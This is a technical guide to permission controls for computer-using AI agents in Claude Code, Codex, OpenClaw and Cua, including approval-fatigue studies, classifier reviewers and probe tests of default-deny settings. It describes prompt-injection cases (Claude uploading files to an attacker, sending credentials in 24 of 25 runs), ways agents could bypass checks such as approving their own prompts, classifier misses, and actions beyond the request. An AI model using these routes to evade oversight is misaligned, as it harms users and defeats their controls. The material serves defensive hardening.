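    else:                                   # typing and key presses
        window = focused_window()
    if window is None or window.app_id not in approved:
        return "deny"
    level = approved[window.app_id]         # for example "view-only"
    return "allow" if call.name in ACTIONS[level] else "deny"
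```

The sketch blocks input when it can't identify a window, so it denies by default. A drag needs the check at both ends, because it can move a file from one application into another. The harness should also identify an application by something more reliable than its displayed name, since any program can use the name "Calendar". Cua's permission files identify applications by bundle identifier on macOS and by the program's full path on Windows and Linux.

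The check has to run immediately before each action, including each action in a batch. Suppose the user has approved the calendar, and a chat notification slides over the Delete button after the model receives its screenshot. A check just before the click detects the chat application and blocks the click. But if the calendar itself has scrolled, the check allows the click because the calendar is approved, and the click may delete a different meeting.

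OpenClaw says it partly addresses this by requiring each action with coordinates to include the identifier of the screenshot they came from. The action also identifies the display, so OpenClaw refuses the click if someone has reconnected a monitor or changed its layout. OpenClaw warns that the screenshot may still be out of date, because an application can change what it shows at any time. Just before clicking, a harness could also compare the area around the target with the same area in the screenshot, and refuse to click if they differ.

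A harness can also send input to a chosen window instead of whichever window is on top. Cua's sample click policy allows only input sent this way, and only in the background. It blocks clicks on the desktop as a whole, which always go to the foreground.

### Claude's tiers

Enabling computer use in Claude Code doesn't give Claude access to any applications. The first time Claude needs one in a session, the user sees a prompt listing the applications Claude is requesting, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and the number of other applications that Claude Code will hide. The user can allow the request for the rest of the session or deny it. Clipboard access carries a separate risk, because the clipboard may hold a password the user has just copied from somewhere else.

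What Claude can do in an approved application depends on its category:

| Application | What Claude may do after approval | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and trading platforms | View only | None |
| Terminals and code editors | Click only | Equivalent to shell access |
| Finder | Full control | Can read or write any file |
| System Settings | Full control | Can change system settings |
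| Everything else | Full control | None |

In the view-only tier, Claude can't act on a website with the mouse and has to use a browser tool, where site-by-site approval can apply. Claude can still see whatever the browser shows in a screenshot, including private data and planted instructions.

The click-only tier stops Claude from typing a command into a terminal, but a click can still start a program. Many code editors have a Run button, and Claude may have written the code it runs, so the warning about shell access is fair.

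Giving Claude full control of every other application is a permissive default. A new kind of application gets full control if Anthropic has not put it in a restricted category, and so does an ordinary banking application, unless Anthropic counts it as a trading platform. The approval prompt reduces the risk, since Claude can't use any of these applications until the user agrees. The design is therefore default-ask for opening an application and default-allow for actions inside it. Its protection depends on the user reading the prompt, which people often don't do. A stricter design would start every uncategorised application at view-only and let the user raise the level, but the user would have another decision to make for each one.

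Anthropic's guides disagree about trading platforms. The Claude Code guide puts them in the view-only tier, while the Cowork guide lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications as off-limits by default. An owner who needs them blocked is safer adding them to the blocklist in the desktop app's settings, which automatically refuses Claude's requests to use them. The command-line version doesn't have this list yet. The list blocks only the applications on it, so a request to use any other application still leads to a prompt.

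Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but tells users not to rely on this training instead of blocking sensitive applications. It advises against approving banking, healthcare and government applications.

Claude Code also leaves its own terminal window out of screenshots, so the model can't read text there through them. When the user presses Escape to stop Claude, Claude Code intercepts the key press so that an attacker can't use it, through a planted instruction, to dismiss a dialog.

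### Codex's exclusions

Codex also needs approval for each application, but OpenAI doesn't let it control terminals or Codex itself even with approval, because that could get around Codex's security policies. A command typed into the user's terminal would run outside the sandbox and wouldn't be checked against the command rules. If Codex could click in its own window, it might approve its own requests.

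Codex also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve macOS security and privacy prompts. Otherwise, an agent with permission to click could use it to get more permissions. Claude Code warns users about terminals and lets them decide, whereas Codex users can't approve one even by mistake. However, OpenAI names only terminal applications, and many code editors contain a terminal, so users should be as careful about approving an editor as about approving a shell.

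A user who chooses "Always allow" lets Codex use that application in future tasks without asking, until the user removes it from a list in the Codex settings. OpenAI recommends this option only for applications that users trust Codex to operate automatically. It suits a calculator or an application that Codex is testing, but not a calendar or mail program, because a later task might involve an invitation or message with planted instructions.

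"Always allow" is riskier when nobody can see the screen, as in locked use. For locked use, Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in the macOS unlocking process and checks that each attempt belongs to an active, trusted computer-use task. The authorization is brief and covers only that attempt, and other applications can't use it. These checks confirm that Codex is the program unlocking the Mac, but not that the user wants the click it makes next.

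OpenAI advises users to stay present for tasks that involve accounts, payments, credentials or security settings. A person who starts locked use from another device can't fully follow this advice, so they should first remove from the "Always allow" list any application that could send, delete or pay for something.

### OpenClaw's switches and time limit

OpenClaw limits mouse and keyboard control with several separate switches and a time limit. Its agent operates a Mac through a gateway, a central program that passes requests to paired devices. Before the agent can click, the tool policy, the gateway's command policy and a setting in the Mac application must all permit it, and OpenClaw must have the macOS Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions. The default coding profile doesn't include the computer tool, and the Mac setting and the gateway command are both off by default. A sandboxed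 agent can use the tool only if the tool is also on a second list.

An administrator or the owner turns on the gateway command for a limited time:

```
/phone arm computer 30m
```

Desktop control turns itself off after 30 minutes. An older command, `/phone arm all`, deliberately leaves out desktop control, so someone who has long used it to enable a phone's functions doesn't also give the agent control of the Mac. Claude Code applies the same caution to wildcards in allow rules.

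While the command is on, OpenClaw doesn't confirm individual actions. On macOS 27.2 and earlier, none of the five layers restricts the agent to particular applications, so it can click in anything on the desktop for half an hour. A user who wants the agent to control only the calendar has to close every other application. The time limit still prevents a forgotten permission from lasting for months.

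An owner can remove the time limit by adding the command to the gateway's permanent allow-list, and that entry stays in force after someone runs `/phone disarm`. A matching deny-list entry overrides it. OpenClaw also types text one character at a time, so cancelling a task while the agent is typing stops the rest of the message.

### The Cua driver's manifest and policy file

Cua comes closest to default-deny for the desktop, but only if the owner configures it. In its `standard` mode, the default for local use, the agent can click, type and scroll without permission prompts. Its `bounded` mode, for unattended agents, requires a manifest, a file that lists the permitted tools and applications, and blocks everything else.

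A manifest that lets an agent click in one calendar application, but not type, could look like this:

```yaml
version: 3
expires_after: 1h
idle_timeout: 10m

allow:
  tools: [start_session, end_session, get_window_state, click]

resources:
  apps:
    - bundle_id: com.example.Calendar
      windows: all
  desktop:
    display: false
```

The last line stops the agent from capturing the whole display or clicking by screen coordinates, so it has to work through the calendar's windows. Cua also blocks access to the clipboard because the manifest doesn't mention it. The permission expires after an hour.

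Cua's driver refuses to start if a manifest combines a list of permitted websites with general tools such as `click` and `type_text`, because those tools act on whatever tab is open and the list wouldn't restrict them. Cua tells owners to run browser work and desktop work in two separate copies of the driver, and to keep the desktop copy away from the browser. The desktop copy needs its own manifest, because a `standard` copy without one can type into any window, including the browser that the other copy is supposed to restrict.

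Cua also accepts a policy file, which lists tools and the arguments they may take, such as typed text of at most 500 characters. The driver checks the denied tools first, then the allowed tools, then the rules on arguments, and refuses any call that matches none of them. An argument rule ignores arguments it doesn't mention, so on Windows a call can satisfy a rule about an application's `bundle_id` and still start a different program, because other arguments take priority over `bundle_id`. Cua's example for Windows therefore fixes the program's path and forbids the arguments that would override it.

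A policy file protects nothing if the driver doesn't load it. Cua's *Permission policies*, the documentation as of July 2026, describes a dangerous fallback that Cua has since changed:

| Situation | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy file set | Every call allowed | The permission mode and any manifest decide |
| File set but missing | Warning in the log, every call allowed | The driver doesn't start |
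| File present but invalid | The driver doesn't start | The driver doesn't start |

Under the July behaviour, if an owner mistyped the file's location, the driver ran with no policy and the only sign was a line in a log. Now the owner finds out at startup. An owner who never sets a policy still gets `standard` mode (the first row), which lets the agent use the mouse and keyboard freely. The agent can't change these settings through a tool call, and the owner has to restart the driver to change them.

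Each layer in Cua can only narrow what the others allow, so a permissive policy file can't widen the access that a strict manifest allows. In `standard` and `bounded` modes, the driver also refuses to click or type into macOS security prompts, although the agent may read them. Cua warns that code running inside the driver's process can bypass its policies, and that they don't cover malware running under the same user account.

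### What macOS 27.3 adds

The limits in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Cua all depend on the agent's own software working correctly. macOS 27.3 adds a limit in the operating system, which would still hold if that software had a fault. macOS 27.3 was in its third public beta on 1 December 2026, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026), and International Business Times expected its release that month.

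*macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) relays a report that Apple will handle the new Accessibility permission through entitlements, which are special rights it gives to particular developers. An agent's harness will therefore probably need the other new permission, System & App Protection Override.

Instead of choosing which applications a program can control, a user can let it bypass the protections altogether, according to an Apple support document quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026). The program can then control the whole Mac, see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke. If an agent only has to manage meetings, the user should choose just the calendar. If the harness was then wrong about which window was under the pointer, macOS should still keep it out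 of the mail program.

Apple has also changed the screens for Full Disk Access. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* traces the concern about this access to September 2026, when the columnist Jason Aten noticed that Meta's Muse agent could read his messages although he thought he had refused permission. Meta replied that he must have granted it. The new screen makes the user review and accept a list of consequences, such as "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data". *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes a further addition, Private Folders, which lets an application request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk.

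Some developers think the warnings go too far. According to *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de, the developer Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the permission that window managers and keyboard launchers need. He objects that the screens mix the rights a program receives with what could happen if it misused them. For example, they mention signed-in banking and health sites, although the permission gives no direct access to protected files and doesn't let a program record the screen or read what someone types in protected password fields.

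That complaint is persuasive for a program that only moves windows, but weaker for an agent that can click in a browser. Such an agent can use any site where the user is signed in, and a planted instruction may cause it to. Kulik proposes permissions that match what a program does, which would help with agents too.

Early testers could switch off some of the new privacy features, but TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the third beta removed that option. Limiting an agent to chosen applications also depends on developers, who have to update their programs to work with limited access. If a harness fails without the full bypass, many users will probably grant the bypass. Someone whose agent already has full control should remove the permission after upgrading and grant it again with a list of applications.

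In macOS 27, company administrators lost their old way of granting the Accessibility permission. In the Apple developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an Apple engineer points them to a replacement, a setting in Apple's newer system for managing company devices.

### What an approved application can still do

Approving an agent for an application doesn't limit what it does inside that application. If the user approves an agent for the calendar so that it can delete one meeting, it can also invite strangers and share the whole calendar, because the user can. An agent that needs a mail program to read messages can also use it to send them. Neither Claude's tiers nor the macOS override distinguishes between these actions, and a Cua manifest that allows `click` in the calendar allows it on every button.

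Approving one application can also give an agent access to files and programs outside it. The Open and Save dialogs in a word processor can show files from anywhere on the disk, and an application that runs scripts or plug-ins may start other programs. The application's name in an approval prompt is therefore only a rough guide to what the user is granting, and the warnings Claude Code gives for Finder and terminals partly apply to many applications that have no warning.

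When a service has its own tool, the owner can usually avoid the problem. For example, they can allow the calendar tool with rules on its arguments and keep the calendar application off the approved list. The agent can then delete meetings only through the tool, where the harness can check which meeting each call would delete. If the agent has to use the application, a restricted login is the next best limit, because the provider enforces it whatever happens on the screen.

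A harness can also check which control is under the pointer. macOS lets a program with the right permission read the labels of buttons in other applications, so the harness could let the agent move around the calendar freely but require approval for a click on "Delete". Some applications don't label their controls, and the harness should require approval for clicks on those too. It should also check key presses, since selecting a meeting and pressing the Delete key may remove it without a click.

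## Keeping approval requests few enough to be read

Requiring approval for clicks on "Delete" and on unlabelled controls adds to the requests the user already gets about emails, payments and shell commands. Asking lets the user allow calls that a refusal would block, but a request protects the user only if they read it, and each extra request leaves less attention for the others. Default-ask therefore works best when few calls reach it.

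### How people answer approval requests

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes this often-quoted figure to the product's usage data. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These figures count approvals, not how many prompts people read or how many approved calls were harmful. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Attentive users would also show some of that gap, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

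Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with a classifier. But the setting was equally artificial throughout each session, so its artificiality doesn't explain why testers got worse as the prompts accumulated.

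Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to do this, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Warning people about the risks may therefore not help much.

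### A 2025 study of requests for personal data

Developers can at least read the commands they approve. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how members of the public answer when an agent asks to share their personal data. They recruited 205 people in the US through Prolific, an online research panel, and discarded two invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 permission questions about areas such as travel, health and finance, choosing to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five of the questions, the agent also asked for data the task didn't need. Every question carried a warning that this might happen.

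The researchers counted an answer as appropriate if the person shared what the task needed and withheld the rest. Nobody answered appropriately for every type of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the types. Participants shared too much far more often than too little, and only 3.0% never shared too much. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they judged it unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful. When a task required a Social Security number, they withheld it about 46% of the time.

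The scenarios were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose. But they made these mistakes within 20 questions, in a study of about 18 minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to explain most of them. People often couldn't tell what the task needed.

Wu and colleagues suggest having a model predict each person's answers to approval requests so that the agent can ask less often. Their model's predictions matched people's answers 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. But such a model can also learn a person's habit of sharing too much, so a prediction that matches their answer may still be unsafe.

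### A day of 200 calls

Suppose the ten-tool agent makes 200 calls in a day, one of which is harmful. Of the 200, 120 read or search files, 67 edit files or run commands inside the project, and 13 fetch pages, send email or change the calendar. The user needs 30 seconds to examine a request properly and is willing to spend ten minutes a day doing so, which is enough for 20 requests.

```
chance of catching it = q × min(1, B / P) × r

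q = chance that the harmful call leads to a request
B = requests the user can examine in a day (here 20)
P = requests the user receives in a day
r = chance that the user recognises the harm on examining it
```

| Calls that need approval | Requests a day | Time to examine all of them | Share examined in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 200 | 100 minutes | 10% |
| All except reads and searches | 80 | 40 minutes | 25% |
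| Only calls that reach outside the project | 13 | 6.5 minutes | 100% |

If the harmful call triggers a request and the user always recognises harm, the last column is also the chance of catching the call. A user who recognises harm half the time has half that chance.

Each row leaves some calls out of the approval requests, and the harmful one may be among them. If reads are allowed without asking, the user still catches more harmful calls than if asked about everything, as long as reads make up less than 60% of the harmful calls. At 60%, the user would catch 25% of the remaining 40%, which is the same 10% they would catch if asked about every call. In the third row, edits and commands run without approval, so something else has to limit them.

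The tester study suggests real results would be worse. Suppose people catch 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 requests and 5% after that, and the harmful call is equally likely to come at any point. They would catch it 8% of the time with 200 requests, 12.5% with 80, and 17% with 13. Cutting requests from 200 to 13 would about double the rate, but about five in six harmful calls would still get through.

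Users therefore need fewer requests, and requests they can understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that products show the most information for file edits and plans, while requests to run a command usually show one line of raw text. A better request would name the effect, such as "delete 14 files that have no backup". Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest showing whether the user can recover from the action.

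### Allowing safe reads

The simplest way to cut requests is to stop asking about calls that change nothing. Claude Code does this for file reads in the working directory and for a fixed set of shell commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. The `find` command usually only searches for files, but it can also delete them, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks for approval when a `find` command includes an action such as `-delete`. It also asks about any command it can't fully parse.

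When an agent can read without approval, the owner no longer checks what enters its context, which may include private data and planted instructions. The owner can limit the damage by blocking reads of files that hold passwords and keys, and by still requiring approval for tools that send data out.

One answer from the user can cover a whole group of reads. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time Claude's file tools try to read something outside the working directories. The user can allow such reads from then on or block them in every later session.

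### Remembering an approval

When a user chooses "don't ask again", the harness stops asking about anything that answer covers, so approving one command may also approve hundreds of later ones. Claude Code remembers a shell approval for the whole repository, but an approval to edit files only until the session ends. It offers to remember an answer only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow. If the user approves a chain of commands this way, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five.

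Many users end up with much broader rules. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a Bash allow rule by June 2026, and many of these rules allow an interpreter, such as `Bash(python:*)`. Since Python can run any other program, such a rule allows almost everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with checks turned off.

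Some users turn off the requests altogether. Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode. That is below the level of about 43% at which default-deny stops being the safer choice in the ten-tool example. The share of sessions without checks may be higher, because users can also switch modes partway through.

A harness shouldn't automatically turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule. Salerno and colleagues note that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Remembering approval of an exact command for one session is a safer default, because a mistaken approval then expires even if no one notices it.

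### Letting a sandbox stand in for the prompt

A sandbox can replace approval of each command with a fixed limit on what commands can reach. Claude Code can run shell commands inside such a limit and ask only when a command needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The same reduction would cut the 80 requests in the example to about 13.

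OpenAI's figures are similar. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted someone.

The user gives up the chance to object to anything inside the boundary, such as a command that ruins the project's own files. Version control covers much of that risk if the work is committed. Skipping approval inside the boundary also depends on drawing the boundary correctly. Anthropic describes a case in which a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account through Anthropic's programming interface, which the network rules had to allow because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the session's own.

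A sandbox around the shell doesn't reduce approval requests for the calendar, email or mouse, because those tools act outside it. Requests for those tools make up most of the 13 left in the example.

### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model decides most of the remaining approval requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad call, and tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons through only the calls the first stage flagged.

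Anthropic published these error rates for the two stages:

| Test | Calls | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the request, wrongly allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out, wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If all 80 non-read calls in the example went to the classifier, the first stage alone would wrongly block about seven a day. Both stages together would wrongly block about one every three days, but they also let more harmful calls through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic ran these tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5.

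In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the repository's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher miss rate for an early version of the classifier when they made requests deliberately ambiguous.

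The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that it allowed. Anthropic nevertheless says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Anthropic also cites an independent evaluation in which none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded in auto mode. But with no safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models. The models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result, so it is weak evidence that the classifier works.

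Codex has a similar feature, which applies only to actions that would leave the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 such actions in OpenAI's sample. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. In artificial tests, the reviewing model stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond the request. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead it and that it does not guarantee security.

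A classifier that never sees tool results is poorly placed to judge mouse actions, because screenshots are tool results. If it reviewed a click, it would receive the position but not the image showing what was there. Anthropic lets an owner attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier reads that note. A hook could use the note to name the application in front after each screenshot, but limits on applications would still have to provide most of the protection.

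Checking an action against the user's wishes also fails when the user has passed on an attacker's instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so a classifier had no mismatch to detect, and the employee would probably have approved the action too. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

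In Claude Code's auto mode, explicit ask rules still prompt the user, so the owner can write them for emails, payments and deletions and leave ordinary commands to the classifier. The user then sees a handful of requests a day, each about something hard to undo. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who also learns that something is wrong.

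### Runs with nobody present

In an unattended run, nobody reviews approval requests, so asking cannot catch a harmful call. The harness has to refuse any call that needs approval, as Joshi's rule for unattended runs requires. Approving the call after a delay would still allow it by default.

These settings refuse, or stop the agent from asking:

| Harness | Setting | A call that would have prompted |
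|---|---|---|
| Claude Code run by a script (`claude -p`) | Manual mode | Refused unless an allow rule, a hook or the developer's code approves it |
| Claude Code and the Agent SDK | `dontAsk` | Refused, even if the prompt would have come from an ask rule |
| Agent SDK for TypeScript | `permissionPrompts: 'none'` | Refused unless a hook approves it |
| Codex | `approval_policy = "never"` | Codex doesn't ask, and commands stay within the sandbox |

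The owner should set the mode explicitly. Before version 2.1.302, some scripted Claude Code runs could start in auto mode by default, for example if the owner had turned off usage reporting. In Manual mode, the job waits while a `canUseTool` function waits for a person, but `dontAsk` mode skips the function.

Codex's `never` setting relies on the sandbox for protection. It also disables the reviewing model, because that model only handles requests that would otherwise go to a person, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

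Auto mode can run unattended, but its last safeguard is then weaker. If a session reaches the limit on blocked actions and nobody is there to ask, it keeps working, although the blocked action doesn't run. An owner who wants the job to stop after repeated refusals has to build that in.

If an overnight job leaves its irreversible steps for a person, a refusal need not waste the rest of the work. An agent that prepares invoices can save each email as a draft and list the payments it would make, using tools that cannot send email or make payments. In the morning, the owner checks the amounts and recipients in the drafts and the list together, then sends what is correct.

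## Testing that an unnamed tool is refused

An overnight job is safe to leave unattended only if the harness refuses the calls its owner expects it to refuse. No single settings file shows whether it will, so a reviewer should test this by giving the agent a harmless tool that no rule mentions and checking whether the agent can run it.

### A harmless tool that leaves a trace

The test tool, or probe, adds a line to a file:

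```python
def write_marker():
    """Test tool. Adds one line to the probe log."""
    with open("/tmp/probe.log", "a") as log:
        log.write("ran\n")
    return "Marker added"
```

The reviewer offers this function through a local MCP server called "probe" and asks the agent to call it once. Its name in Claude Code is therefore `mcp__probe__write_marker`. A new line in the file proves that the function ran. The agent's account is weaker evidence, since a model may report a refusal without having made the call. In a similar exercise at UT Austin, students ask Codex to write a file outside the folders it may write to, deny the request, and confirm that no file appeared.

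An empty log doesn't prove a refusal, because the server may have failed to start or the model may never have tried the tool. The reviewer should begin with a rule that allows the probe and check that a line appears in the log. They then remove the rule, ask again, and look in the transcript for a call followed by a refusal. If Claude Code asks for permission, they should answer "No". Choosing "don't ask again" could save an allow rule, and later runs would test that rule instead of the fallback verdict.

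Some harnesses also rely on the labels that servers give their tools, so a second copy of the probe, labelled read-only, is worth adding. In `restricted` mode, Docker's agent should refuse the unlabelled copy and run the labelled one.

### Expected results in each permission mode

The reviewer repeats the test in every mode that people can use. The last column assumes that the hook described earlier is in place, which refuses any tool not on its own list.

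| Claude Code session | Rules alone | With the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks | Refuses |
| `acceptEdits` | Asks | Refuses |
| `plan` | Depends on the session, so record it | Refuses |
| `auto` | The classifier decides | Refuses |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Refuses |
| Scripted run (`claude -p`), no mode set | Refuses | Refuses |

In auto mode, the classifier will probably allow the probe, because adding a line to a log is harmless. That is how auto mode should work, but it means auto mode isn't default-deny. A more dangerous probe would test the classifier's judgement of one call, not whether the harness refuses unnamed tools. The reviewer should run the `bypassPermissions` test on a disposable machine. They should also install the same mods that people use, because a mod can override a hook.

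Next, the reviewer asks the agent to start a subagent that has the probe and to have the subagent call it. The hook should refuse this call too, because hooks from settings files also run inside subagents. With rules alone, the subagent's result may differ from the main agent's, because a subagent of a `dontAsk` session can run in another mode. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the subagent's mode and applies the same checks to its calls as to the main agent's. Subagents in Docker's agent inherit the session's mode.

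For the unattended run, the reviewer starts Claude Code from a script:

```bash
claude -p "Call the write_marker tool once and report the result" \
  --permission-mode dontAsk --allowedTools "Read"
```

The command should finish without waiting for anyone, and the log should stay empty. The reviewer should run it again without `--permission-mode`, since many scheduled jobs start that way. If people use Claude Code's cloud sessions, those need their own test, because Anthropic says they silently ignore `dontAsk` in a settings file. A project that refuses the probe on a laptop may not refuse it in the cloud.

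### One click on a disposable machine

Mouse control needs a separate test, because a rule may have the wrong name for the click tool or an update may have renamed it. On a virtual machine with no accounts, the reviewer opens a local page with a button that counts its clicks. They leave the click tool out of the rules and ask the agent to press the button. The counter should stay at zero, and the transcript should show a refused click. The reviewer then allows the click tool and repeats the request to check that the agent can press the button when permitted.

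With Cua's driver, the reviewer can use a policy file that allows only `get_window_state`. A click should then fail with the error "tool 'click' is not allowed by the YAML policy".

If the counter rises even though the harness refused the click, the agent has pressed the button another way, probably with the keyboard. The rules then need to cover key presses too. If the harness approves applications one at a time, the reviewer should put the page in an application that nobody has approved. If the harness accepts batches, the reviewer should also request a screenshot and a click together, and the click should still fail.

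### Rules that match nothing

Some tools have a rule that doesn't work, but the owner believes they are covered because the rule exists. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that research on enforcing permissions assumes that the policy is written correctly. It suggests that mistakes in writing policies may cause at least as much real-world risk as failures to enforce them, but nobody has measured this. The reviewer should therefore test each important deny rule with one harmless call that it ought to stop.

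A deny rule can fail because it uses a tool's display label instead of its real name. For example, Claude Code shows "Stop Task" in the transcript for the tool named `TaskStop`, so a deny rule for `Stop Task` matches nothing and the tool stays available. Claude Code warns about this at startup, and an editor can catch it earlier with SchemaStore's settings schema, which lists the real names of the built-in tools. But the schema accepts any name that begins with `mcp__`, so it misses misspelled server names, and so does Claude Code's own check.

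A path rule may name a tool that Claude Code doesn't check against paths. If the owner denies `Grep(docs/**)`, Claude Code and the schema both accept the rule, but Grep can still search `docs`. The reliable way to find the fault is to try a search there. The owner should write `Read(docs/**)` instead, and `Edit(docs/**)` in place of `Write(docs/**)`. A path's meaning also depends on where the settings file is, so `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal file protects a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the `secrets` folder in each project.

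Claude Code also drops a malformed rule, keeps the others, and shows a warning when an interactive session starts. If a stray comma makes a user or project file invalid JSON, it rejects the whole file. In an interactive session, a dialog lets the user fix the file, exit or continue without it. A scripted run continues without the file. It still refuses the probe, but it loses any deny rule in that file for project files that hold passwords, so the agent can read them. The owner should run `claude doctor` after changing the settings to check for dropped rules and files.

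Finally, an organisation's policy file may be missing or unreadable. Anthropic documents a different response for each case:

| State of the managed settings file | What Claude Code does | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Starts without it | `/status` doesn't list the file as a source |
| Not valid JSON | Refuses to start | An error names the file |
| The operating system denies access | Starts without it | `/status` and `claude doctor` record the failure |
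| Another read error, with no other managed policy | Exits at startup | A message tells the user to contact an administrator |

The case in the third row is the most dangerous because an administrator can cause it by trying to be careful. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a policy file whose file permissions are too strict has the same effect as no policy. The administrator should check `/status` from an ordinary employee's account, since their own account may be able to read a file that the employee's can't.

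### When the checker itself fails

A harness fails closed if it blocks a call when its checker crashes, times out or can't parse the call, and fails open if it lets the call run. Cua's driver fails closed when its policy is written in Rego, a policy language, because an error in evaluating it blocks the call. Claude Code's auto mode also denies an action if its classifier returns no usable verdict.

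Claude Code's hooks fail open by default. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, on most systems Claude Code treats exit code 1, unlike code 2, as an error that doesn't block the call. An uncaught error in a Python script produces code 1, so if the script that refuses unlisted tools crashes this way, the call continues to the remaining permission checks. The call also continues if the script hangs for ten minutes, the default time limit. In `dontAsk` mode, the later checks still refuse the probe. In `bypassPermissions` mode, where the owner relies on the hook most, nothing else stops it.

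Since version 2.1.295, the owner can make a failed hook block the call:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "*",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["/opt/agent/named_tools.py"],
        "timeout": 10,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

To test `onFailure`, the reviewer adds `raise RuntimeError("test")` as the first line of the script and asks the agent to read a file. Claude Code should block the call, even though reading is on the list. Deleting the script is a poor test because Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script, so Claude Code would block the call even without `onFailure`.

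A hook's matcher can also fail silently. `mcp__desktop` covers every tool from the "desktop" server in a permission rule, but it matches no tool in a hook's matcher, where the owner has to write `mcp__desktop__.*`. The `"*"` above avoids the problem because it runs the hook for every tool.

Anthropic's defaults differ by type of checker. A callback hook in the Agent SDK blocks the call when it times out, but a command hook doesn't, so the owner has to test each checker separately.

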